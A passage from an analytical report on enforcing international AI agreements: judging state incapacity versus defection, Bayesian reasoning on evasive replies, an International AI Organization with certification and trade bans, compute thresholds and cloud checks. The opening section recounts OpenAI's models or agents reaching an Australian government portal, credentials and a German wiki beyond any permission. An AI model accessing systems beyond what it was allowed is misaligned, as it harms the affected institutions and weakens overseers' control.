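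Kwon explained the 29 days and the obscure address by saying that OpenAI had wanted more facts before writing, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts. He said it had since learned to notify victims even with partial information. Still, there are grounds for suspicion. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the notice, though it is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then. On 7 September, three days before the email, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, although some employees had reportedly known about it for weeks. That coverage may have made staying silent look riskier to OpenAI.

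The strongest evidence of good faith is that OpenAI disclosed the breach at all. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found it without the email, and a company set on concealment could have said nothing. However, OpenAI's accounts differed. The email said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, while A News' summary of the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model reached. Further investigation could explain the change, but a treaty body would have to ask OpenAI about it.

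The delay mattered because the portal stayed online with a weakness that others could have used. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a new weakness within about ten hours of its discovery, and OpenAI waited about 70 times as long. No evidence has emerged that anyone else got in, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Australian officials were also responsible for some of the silence. The agency took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

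### When a government answers for a private company

An international agreement would bind the United States, not OpenAI, so a treaty body would also have to consider the US government's role. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, gave the company governmental powers, or later adopted the conduct as its own. OpenAI's test meets none of these conditions.

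A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. Due diligence is the duty to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under a state's control from harming others. It does not require success. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including against private operators.

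The Court had dealt with the question of knowledge in its first case, decided in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. It refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters. But because Albania also controlled most of the evidence, the Court let Britain rely on inference, and it concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. In 1980 the Court considered Iran's failure to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. It found that Iran knew of the danger, had the means to act, and failed to act out of more than negligence. A treaty body would need much the same findings to call a breach defection.

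The inference that worked against Albania fails for the portal because OpenAI itself did not know about the incident in June. It is unclear from the reporting whether OpenAI told Washington before September. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that its models had also read public information on American government sites, and that the companies behind such incidents largely did not know of them in real time. The case that Washington should have known is stronger from July, when the attack on Hugging Face became public. A diligent government could then have asked what else the agents had reached and made OpenAI warn the victims promptly.

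It is doubtful that existing law imposes a general duty of due diligence on states in cyberspace, since the United States and other governments question it, so an AI agreement would have to state the duty explicitly. Australia is considering a domestic version for companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for developers whose models cause harm that they did not take reasonable steps to stop.

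### Five tests

Motives are hard to prove, so a treaty body would need observable signs. The table lists five tests and the evidence from the portal incident on each.

| Test | Suggests incapacity | Suggests defection | The portal incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and budget | Few laws or staff, but growing effort | A rich state with no regulator, or one it has starved of money | Companies notified Australia at their own discretion |
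| Answers to enquiries | Late and incomplete, then corrected | Changes only after outsiders find something | OpenAI offered evidence, but its accounts differed |
| Access granted | Inspectors get in and find poor records | Refusal, or long delays before entry | OpenAI searched its own records |
| Advantage gained | Little or none | A military or commercial lead | Statistics of little value to the company |
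| Repetition | Later breaches are fewer, or reported sooner | The same breach after the state has received help | Several breaches, then a notice within 48 hours |

Laws and budgets are the easiest evidence to check, because most governments publish them. In a poor country, a low oversight budget is weak evidence of deliberate violation. It is fairer to compare a state's spending on oversight with its spending on AI, because a government that subsidises data centres can afford to inspect them.

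Refusing access is a stronger sign of deliberate violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or as a breach in itself. In 1993 North Korea turned away inspectors who wanted to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement without knowing what the sites held. But a state may have honest reasons to keep foreigners away from its AI models, so inspectors should first ask for something less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could count chips and set up cameras in a data centre without seeing any code. A state would have a weaker excuse for refusing these measures.

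The direction of a state's errors also helps show whether it gained an advantage. A badly run ministry makes mistakes that hurt the state about as often as they help it. The false Soviet whaling reports consistently hid illegal catches, a pattern that carelessness would not produce. An AI regulator that lost track of chips only in military data centres would show a similar pattern.

Repeated breaches are a less reliable sign of deliberate violation, because better monitoring finds more incidents, and a state that starts looking may seem worse than one that never does. A compliance body can learn more from how quickly a state reports a breach after discovering it than from the number of breaches. If the body treats every admission as proof of guilt, it will also receive fewer admissions. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses,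 according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

### How much an evasive answer proves

Suppose that, before asking any questions, a treaty body puts the chance that a breach was deliberate at 30 per cent. It then asks the state for an explanation and gets an evasive reply. Suppose also that a defector would reply evasively 80 per cent of the time and a merely incapable state 20 per cent of the time. Of 100 such cases, 30 are defectors, of whom 24 give an evasive reply, and 70 are incapable states, of which 14 do. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

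(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63 per cent.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Evidence | Chance if defector | Chance if incapable | Probability of defection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive reply | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Evasive reply, where frightened officials often evade too | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Full and prompt reply | 20% | 80% | 10% |
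| Evasive reply (as in the first row), then refusal of access | 60% for the refusal | 20% for the refusal | 84% |

The last row assumes that the reply and the refusal are independent. If the same nervous minister was responsible for both, the refusal adds little evidence and the figure should be closer to 63 per cent.

Whether a 63 per cent chance of defection justifies punishment depends on which mistake would do more harm. If punishing an incapable state does twice as much harm as helping a defector, the body should punish only when defection is at least twice as likely as incapacity, which means a probability of at least 67 per cent. At 63 per cent, it should keep asking questions. For a limit on training compute, helping a defector could be the far worse mistake. If it were five times as bad, the threshold would fall to 17 per cent, below the 30 per cent that the body started with, and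 it would punish before asking anything. Few states would sign such an agreement. A more acceptable course is to suspend anything that could help a defector, such as chip deliveries, while the enquiry continues.

### When a capable state chooses not to build a regulator

A government can deliberately fail the first test. If a rich state sets up no regulator, nobody in government learns of violations, and the government can truthfully say it did not know. The United States moved in this direction when its Treasury announced it would delete company ownership information it had already collected.

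Australia is a milder example. In December 2025 its government shelved ten planned mandatory guardrails for AI, giving business what it wanted, according to Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. Eleven months later, after the portal incident, it accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory incident reporting, and announced a regulator. Australia had broken no international promise, and many other governments had no such rules. But if an agreement had required them, Australia could hardly have claimed that it was unable to comply.

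The law of state responsibility already limits incapacity as an excuse. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state cannot plead that events beyond its control prevented compliance if its own conduct created the situation, and it cannot use gaps in its domestic law as a defence. In 2011 an international tribunal held that rich and poor states generally have the same duty to supervise the private companies they sponsor to mine the deep seabed, because companies would otherwise register wherever supervision was weakest. AI developers could likewise move their training to a country without inspectors.

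An agreement could deal with chosen incapacity by setting deadlines after which incapacity no longer excuses a breach.

1. On joining, each state submits a plan for its laws, staff and budget, and says what help it needs.
2. Until the deadline, incapacity excuses a breach as long as the state is carrying out the plan.
3. A state that needs longer must ask before the deadline and show what it has done with its money and any aid.
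4. After the deadline, the lack of a regulator is itself a breach, and the state answers for violations that a working regulator would have found.

Timetables slip easily without such consequences. In September an Australian assistant minister wanted to introduce AI safety bills before the end of 2026, Infobae reported. By November the government planned to introduce them in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

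A state can also meet a deadline on paper by passing a law and appointing a regulator that does nothing, as FATF's low effectiveness marks show. Services Australia has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's email waited for a daily check of the inbox. A treaty body could check by sending each government an unannounced test alert and timing the response.

The deadlines would also be unfair to poor states if the promised aid arrived late, so the time limit for those states should start when they receive the money. Deadlines can also vary by duty. Any government can name a contact for incident reports within weeks, while training people to inspect a data centre may take years. The United States and China would need much less time than others, because they already have the specialists and the money.

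## Certifying countries through an International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and detailed design for an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would use jurisdictional certification, certifying that a country's system of oversight meets a standard rather than certifying single firms or products. Certified countries would trade freely in AI with one another and restrict that trade with everyone else, which would penalize countries that fell short. The design is based partly on FATF's reviews, aviation audits and the audits of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, which can lead ports to detain a deficient country's ships.

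*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name IAIO for a proposed body that would begin as a forum for debate and could later acquire binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. The 2023 version needs much less central power, because countries would handle enforcement through their own trade laws.

Trager and colleagues wanted the first global AI safety summit, which Britain was about to host, to start the process, and they wanted governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months. They noted that 52 governments had negotiated the Chicago Convention on aviation in about a month in 1944. Three years after the summit, nobody has founded an IAIO. Two separate groupings have appeared instead:

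- In July 2026, 29 countries, among them Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, which China had proposed. Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which mentions no certificates or trade rules.
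- In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### Standards and certificates

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with companies and national regulators. Trager and colleagues propose starting with public safety threats from frontier systems, because governments agree more about those than about matters such as privacy. Each government could choose its own way of meeting the standards.

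Good standards may depend on secrets. If a company finds a method that makes training ten times more efficient, a threshold based on computing power should fall tenfold, but explaining why would reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began to use intelligence from national governments after its inspectors missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA limits such material to a few staff and punishes leaks. Alternatively, a government could recommend a standard without explaining it, although they concede that this would persuade fewer people. China, for example, would have little reason to accept a stricter limit that the United States did not explain.

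The IAIO would then check whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. Like FATF, it would assess how well the laws work as well as whether they exist. National regulators, not IAIO staff, would inspect the companies, which would keep technical secrets within the country and let regulators act quickly. But the IAIO would learn of a secret training run only if the national regulator found and reported it.

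Trager and colleagues cite civil aviation and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as evidence that certification regimes work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, and 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Neither figure isolates the effect of certification, since aircraft also improved and FATF's figure measures whether countries adopted the rules rather than whether money laundering fell.

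Researchers have begun to grade governments on AI without an IAIO. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates their rules for AI agents from S, the highest tier, to D, but these grades carry no trade consequences. A country with an agent policy can reach B, while an S also requires limits on what agents may do, human oversight, traceable records and regulatory action.

### Licences for models, developers and data centres

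To earn a certificate, a country would have to run a licensing system with three parts. The thresholds are examples that the authors expected to adjust.

1. Models. Anyone planning to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would first tell the regulator about the data, the chips and the training method. The developer or an outside party would assess the risks. The regulator could check that the run took place on the declared chips, and it would control who could use or copy the finished model.
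2. Developers. A company that trains large models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before.
3. Data centres. An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would account for every chip it bought, protect models from theft, report customers who train frontier models and turn away unlicensed ones.

Frontier models passed the first threshold long ago. Grok 3 used about 350 times that much computing power, and the largest models of late 2026 have probably used more. Kimi K2 Thinking is more capable than Grok 3 but used only about four times the threshold amount.

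The data-centre threshold has aged worse. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a site with 1,000 H100s reaches 10²⁴ operations in 29 days and could train Kimi K2 Thinking in about four months. An operator just below the threshold could therefore host the training of a very capable model without having to report its customer, though the developer would still need a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the point at which such a rule loses its effect the "enforcement breaking point". Each time regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with better methods, the rule would cover more companies and countries.

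The American rule on renting out chips, in force since 19 November 2026, has a threshold of similar size. It applies once a data centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of linked sites. Trager and colleagues had warned that developers might otherwise split a training run among sites too small to need a licence. But the American rule applies based on who the customers are, whether or not anyone has tested their models.

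### Access to markets as the penalty

Countries would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and export AI chips, models and related products only to certified ones. For the export limits, Trager and colleagues would draw on existing groups of states that restrict sales of weapons technology. Members of those groups agree not to undercut one another, so a buyer refused by one member cannot simply go to another.

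Under the proposal, a certificate would be necessary for exports but probably not sufficient, because governments would likely keep other grounds for refusing a sale. This weakens the reward considerably. China could reform its oversight and earn a certificate, and the United States could still refuse to sell it the best chips.

American policy has moved further from the 2023 design in some respects. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, set up a programme for approving data centres and controlled exports of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. No one enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule rescinded it and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

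The new rule instead requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The US already required such licences for about 40 countries (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026), and the rule has a procedure for adding more (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a standard that a country could meet to be free of the requirement. Supplying such a standard would be the IAIO's main contribution.

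### Why states would enforce the bans, and how they might stop

A state that punishes a violator usually loses some trade, while all the others share the benefit, so each waits for someone else to act. Trager and colleagues would make the import and export bans a condition of certification in the stronger version of their plan. Suppose a member earns 3 units a year from AI trade with an uncertified country and 20 from trade with certified ones. If the bans are voluntary, the member can keep the 3 and leave the punishing to others, but if they are compulsory, it risks losing the 20 by continuing to trade with the uncertified country.

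According to the paper, this reverses the usual free-rider problem, because laws that each state has already passed enforce the bans by default, and states that want leniency have to organise to change the rules. The paper adds that international shipping rules have worked this way. The reasoning is sound for small members, but if a large market ignored the bans, the IAIO would have to withdraw its certificate and every other member would have to stop trading with it. Each member would then again hope to avoid the cost.

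Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could lead others to leave, which would reduce the agreement to its weaker, voluntary form or destroy it. The table illustrates how, using invented figures for AI trade among four members (W, X, Y and Z) and between each member and a large market.

| Member | Trade with the large market | With W | With X | With Y | With Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
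| W | 60 | – | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| X | 45 | 20 | – | 15 | 20 |
| Y | 35 | 10 | 15 | – | 40 |
| Z | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | – |

When the large market leaves, the compulsory bans make each remaining member choose between trading with it and trading with the rest. Only W trades more with the large market than with the other members, by 60 to 40, so W leaves. X would have stayed if W had, but 65 of its 100 units of trade are now with countries outside the agreement, so it leaves too. Y and Z then each have 60 units of trade outside and only 40 with each other, so they also leave. If W had done 45 units of its trade with the large market instead of 60, all four would have stayed.

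If bans were voluntary, members could trade with both sides instead of having to choose. That would make the agreement more likely to survive, but the large market would risk little by leaving.

The paper also cites a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Mitchell's caution about the ozone regime applies here too, since states may agree to such provisions mainly when the problem is easier to solve.

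### Inspection for countries that cannot do their own

Many countries could not build a regulator able to examine frontier AI. The IAIO would monitor companies for any government that asked, and that government would keep the power to punish them. Sharing one inspectorate would be cheaper than building dozens, and foreign buyers might trust it more than a small national office. It would also help countries whose computer security is too weak to protect the data inspectors collect. The IAIO would also send experts to train national staff.

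*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager et al., 2023) links help with meeting international standards to access, since countries that meet the standards could obtain more advanced AI. Experience in aviation suggests that access can be slow to follow. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, and the country resolved its Significant Safety Concern, but the European Union kept Kyrgyz airlines out until 2026.

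### An importer and a leading AI state

A middle-income country that imports its AI and a leading AI state that designs its own chips have sharply different incentives to hold a certificate. The table gives invented values for what each gains or loses by holding one. The leading state appears twice, once under a standard that requires only testing and once under a strict limit on training, which would make it give up the gain of 200 used in earlier examples.

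| Effect of certification | Importer | Leading state, testing standard | Leading state, training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to members' chips and models | +30 | +2 | +2 |
| Sales to members | +10 | +40 | +40 |
| Laws, regulators and tests | −3 | −10 | −10 |
| Lost trade with uncertified countries | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Advantage over rivals given up | 0 | −10 | −200 |
| Total | +32 | +17 | −173 |

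The importer has good reason to join, and neither of two possible problems would change that on its own. If it fears losing access to chips and models whatever it does, as in the earlier example, that access is worth 18 instead of 30, and the total value of joining falls to 20. If a rival bloc offers chips and models worth 25 to countries that stay out, joining is still better by 7. If both are true, joining leaves it 5 worse off.

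Both are at least partly true now. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the American-led supply-chain declaration that the State Department announced on 15 November 2026. The same day, BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, announced new licence requirements for both countries, although the Emirates got an exception for deals among approved companies. On the other side, Indonesia and Brazil, which also face the new requirements, are founding members of WAICO, according to Xinhua and Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. WAICO has not promised its members chips, and Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, so the rival offer is still small.

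Countries that import chips may well respond to pressure over access to them. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The American rule also allows import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, which resembles one of the two parts of the 2023 design. A country in Malaysia's position would gain much more from an IAIO certificate that replaced the American licence requirement than from one that added to it.

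For the leading state, the incentive holds only under the mild standard. Trager and colleagues give reasons such a state would want to join: its companies could sell everywhere under one set of rules, foreign competitors could not undercut them by skipping safety tests, and a disaster anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry, as nuclear accidents did. These reasons are real but modest. If members enforced only half of the import ban against the leading state, a certificate would protect 20 of its sales instead of 40, and its total would fall from +17 to −3. Members would be tempted to enforce the ban only partly because their own businesses would depend on the leading state's models.

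The United States fits this column best, though Taiwan makes most of its advanced chips. President Trump opposes global AI rules and has warned that they could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). China has its own chip designers but far fewer chips, so guaranteed access could be very valuable to it, but the design does not offer that.

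### Finding the AI inside a product

The import ban depends on customs officers or regulators being able to tell which AI went into a product. Trager and colleagues would require any AI involved in developing a product to come from a certified country. That rule covers three quite different cases.

An online service that runs a foreign company's model is the easiest to block, because the provider is usually known and a government can order payment firms, app stores and cloud companies to stop dealing with it. A product with a model inside it, such as a car or office software, is harder. The seller can declare which model it uses, but a company can download an open model, train it further and sell it under another name. American firms already quietly use Chinese models, so a ban on uncertified Chinese AI would also affect some American products.

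Products designed with the help of AI are nearly impossible to police. A circuit board looks the same whether an engineer or a model laid it out, and code need not carry any trace of the model that wrote it. The Montreal Protocol's members likewise chose not to ban electronics cleaned with CFCs.

The paper suggests borrowing chain-of-custody audits from forestry and using digital marks that record where a file came from, but acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. Both methods depend on honest companies, because a dishonest one can leave the mark off. The American rule on data centres puts the burden on the supplier instead. If a data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review. An import ban could work the same way for hosted services and built-in models,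 but it would have to exempt goods that were merely designed with AI's help.

### Military systems

Trager and colleagues limit the scheme to civilian AI, arguing that arms control is slow and that companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested roughly $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to set a benchmark for military systems and to give governments practice in monitoring.

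The certification proposal excludes only AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as defence or intelligence. This exclusion is narrower than the one in the Council of Europe's convention, which leaves out national defence altogether. Under the proposal, a commercial model that an army later bought would still have needed a licence when its developer trained it.

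But a government could avoid licensing by giving a training run a military sponsor. It could hold a valid certificate for its civilian oversight while running a secret military project larger than any its licensed companies run. The authors suggest that the organization could also keep a registry of AI chips, but that would reveal such a project only if governments listed their own chips.

### Who would control the board

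Certificates that determine market access would give the IAIO's board a lot of power. One proposed model is the IAEA, which reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. An IAIO could reserve seats for the leading AI states in the same way, with membership changing as others caught up. Other seats could go to countries without frontier developers and to technical and civil-society experts.

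Trager and colleagues were unsure whether the IAIO should be a UN agency. The permanent members of the Security Council agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other states and on aviation safety, but they compete over AI. Trager and colleagues also considered a private non-profit body, like the one that manages internet domain names, and a partnership between governments and companies. Such bodies are quicker to set up but have less legitimacy.

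Disagreement about who should be in charge has since become more open. At the conference that launched WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many governments would see a board with reserved seats for the United States and China as governance by a handful of countries, but neither power is likely to accept a body that could outvote it on its own AI industry.

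A separate panel could decide on certificates, with the country concerned excluded from the vote. That would avoid the problem in the Kimberley Process, where one government can block a decision about itself. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few willing major players could begin if necessary and let their trade policies draw in the rest. A group that began with neither the United States nor China would have little to withhold from countries outside it, and a group with only one of them would look to the other like an alliance against it.

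### Would the bans survive a trade dispute?

An appendix to the 2023 report argues that the restrictions are compatible with world trade law, if that law applies to AI at all. Trade treaties let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. The treaties also contain exceptions for essential security interests. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours rules that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

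World Trade Organization (WTO) judges may also ask whether a restriction is necessary. They consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The authors are confident that the aim is important, but say that the measure's contribution and the alternatives depend on how governments design the bans. A ban on hosted services from countries that do not test their models could pass. A ban on every product designed with uncertified AI would be harder to justify, because officials could not trace most of the products and a government could often test the product itself.

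An older case is closer to the IAIO's method. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but faulted how the United States applied it, partly because it excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from uncertified countries. The judges upheld the policy in 2001, after the United States made it more flexible and tried to negotiate with the countries affected.

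The IAIO's standards would be international and would leave governments free to choose their own methods, which would help it in such a dispute. But a careful developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position as the fishermen with the right nets. The IAIO could use its monitoring service to approve such a company directly, which would make the bans easier to defend. Direct approval would also relieve some of the pressure on the company's government, since the country's best firms could export without national certification.

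## Other proposals that combine aid, listing and trade measures

Trager and colleagues would use trade to make governments oversee AI. Other writers and governments use the same three kinds of tools but rely more on aid, customer checks or inspections. Most say little about what members would do if the United States or China broke the rules.

### Benefits in return for safety rules

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe named his 2024 proposal *Chips for Peace* after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to protect the public and international security, and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to using measures such as export controls on AI chips and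 cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

O'Keefe's proposal uses a share of the benefits as the reward and exclusion from the chip supply as the penalty. O'Keefe expects the United States and its allies to lead, so members would have leverage over small countries and China but very little over the United States.

Atoms for Peace also shows a risk in using powerful technology to reward good behaviour. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund faced less of this problem, because equipment for making CFC-free refrigerators does not help anyone make CFCs. AI chips supplied to a hospital could later be used for a forbidden training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 5,000 donated H100s could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 58 days.

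Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and find two main kinds of benefit-sharing. In one, the leading states distribute AI resources and technology to countries that are behind. In the other, members pool money and researchers in a joint laboratory. What states must do in return depends on the agreement, and the penalty for breaking it is losing the benefits. Leading states may also favor sharing, since it could increase their companies' market share. But a state that supplies the benefits does not lose them by breaking the rules, so A, the forfeited aid in the earlier condition for cheating, is close to zero for the United States.

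Donors also have to choose between aid that is hard to divert and aid that recipients can depend on. Sharing access to a hosted model carries little risk of diversion, but the June order showed how easily a government can withdraw that access. Installed chips are more dependable for the recipient but harder to police.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that American companies renting out computing power take on duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the scheme, a provider would collect information about a customer company, its staff and its intended uses, and would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Heim and other co-authors later proposed that cloud companies also report how much computing power each developer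 uses.

Ansari explains how a provider could do this without reading a customer's data or code. It would add up the chip-hours that each customer used and send a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. Customers could avoid this by dividing their work among providers. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or about 7 million H100-hours, and each provider has to send a warning at half of that. A customer that buys a quarter of the total from each of four companies never triggers a warning. It doesn't need to connect the four sites, because it can train for two weeks with one company, copy the partly trained model and continue with the next.

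Providers would therefore have to share their totals, including across borders, and FATF is the obvious model for organising this. A similar body would write the standard for the customer checks that governments must impose, assess how well each government enforced it, and list those that failed to. Governments that enforced the standard would stay off the list, while chip suppliers and larger cloud companies would penalise listed countries by treating them as risky. Non-members would be assessed in the same way as members, as they are under FATF.

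This could work well for a country whose data centres depend on foreign chips and customers. But it assumes that the leading states will impose the checks at home, and American policy on the checks has been unstable. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centres brings back some of the checks, but only to deny computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries.

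The checks also miss companies that train on their own chips. Google and Meta, for example, would each be their own customer.

### A treaty that could pause a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply to companies and governments, and ideally to military as well as civilian models. Development above a threshold could continue only while auditors found the risk acceptable.

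1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a training threshold and revise it.
2. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings.
3. If they found an unacceptable risk, such as losing control of the system, the government concerned would have to pause the work.
4. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and its handling of risk.
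5. Cloud companies would check their customers and report their use of computing power.
6. Members would follow chip sales through customs and financial records, look for undeclared data centres from a distance, and allow inspections, possibly by an international body.

Scholefield and colleagues think trade and benefit-sharing are the most promising incentives to join their proposed treaty, but their list of provisions includes neither. They also set no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause or for a state that stays outside the treaty. They say the treaty needs both the United States and China, and that member states would be ultimately responsible for enforcing it. The design is therefore strict towards developers but depends on their governments cooperating voluntarily.

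The thresholds in their review also vary widely among advocates of a treaty. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the lowest, and Tolga Bilge and the campaign group PauseAI proposed higher ones. The last column uses the same chip speed as before.

| Training threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 1 |
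| 10²³ | Bilge's draft treaty | About 50 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues' licences | About 500 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal and the EU's AI Act | About 5,000 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order on AI | About 50,000 |

Inspectors could not find every group of 50 chips, and a single chip could exceed the lowest threshold in a month. The higher thresholds are easier to enforce but would exempt capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Miotti and Wasil would have members review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. Revisions that frequent would be possible only if they bound every member automatically, as adjustments do under the Montreal Protocol.

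Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would let a joint international laboratory work above the threshold. Bilge's proposal would open such a laboratory at 10²³ operations and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international institute. Rejecting the exemption closes a loophole, but it also removes a reason for a leading state to join, since a joint laboratory would give that state a lawful way to continue.

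The decision to pause would rest on evidence that governments could easily dispute. The British institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that the tests are also weak evidence of danger. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still give little help to an amateur. A government that did not want to pause could say the tests proved nothing, and others would struggle to tell bad faith from honest disagreement.

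The auditors' independence is another difficulty. Institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models made in their own country, so members would have to accept one another's results. Beijing, for example, would have to trust an American institute's test results for an American model. In China, researchers have identified five institutions that share the work of a safety institute, but no single official one.

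### A cap on training with tougher enforcement

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Members would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and ban some research, including work on more efficient training. The research ban is meant to stop developers from using better methods to build more capable AI within the cap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar cap without such a ban and expects AI to keep improving through better data and algorithms.

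The main reward is protection from a rival's dangerous AI, and members could keep using existing AI systems. States outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips. If a member or an outsider pursued a dangerous project anyway, the coalition could move from economic measures to sabotage or force as a last resort. None of the older regimes in this comparison used force to obtain compliance. The threat might be credible against a small state, but the two countries most able to break the cap have nuclear weapons, and neither could attack the other's data centres without risking a war. For them, the draft depends on close monitoring and shared fear of the technology.

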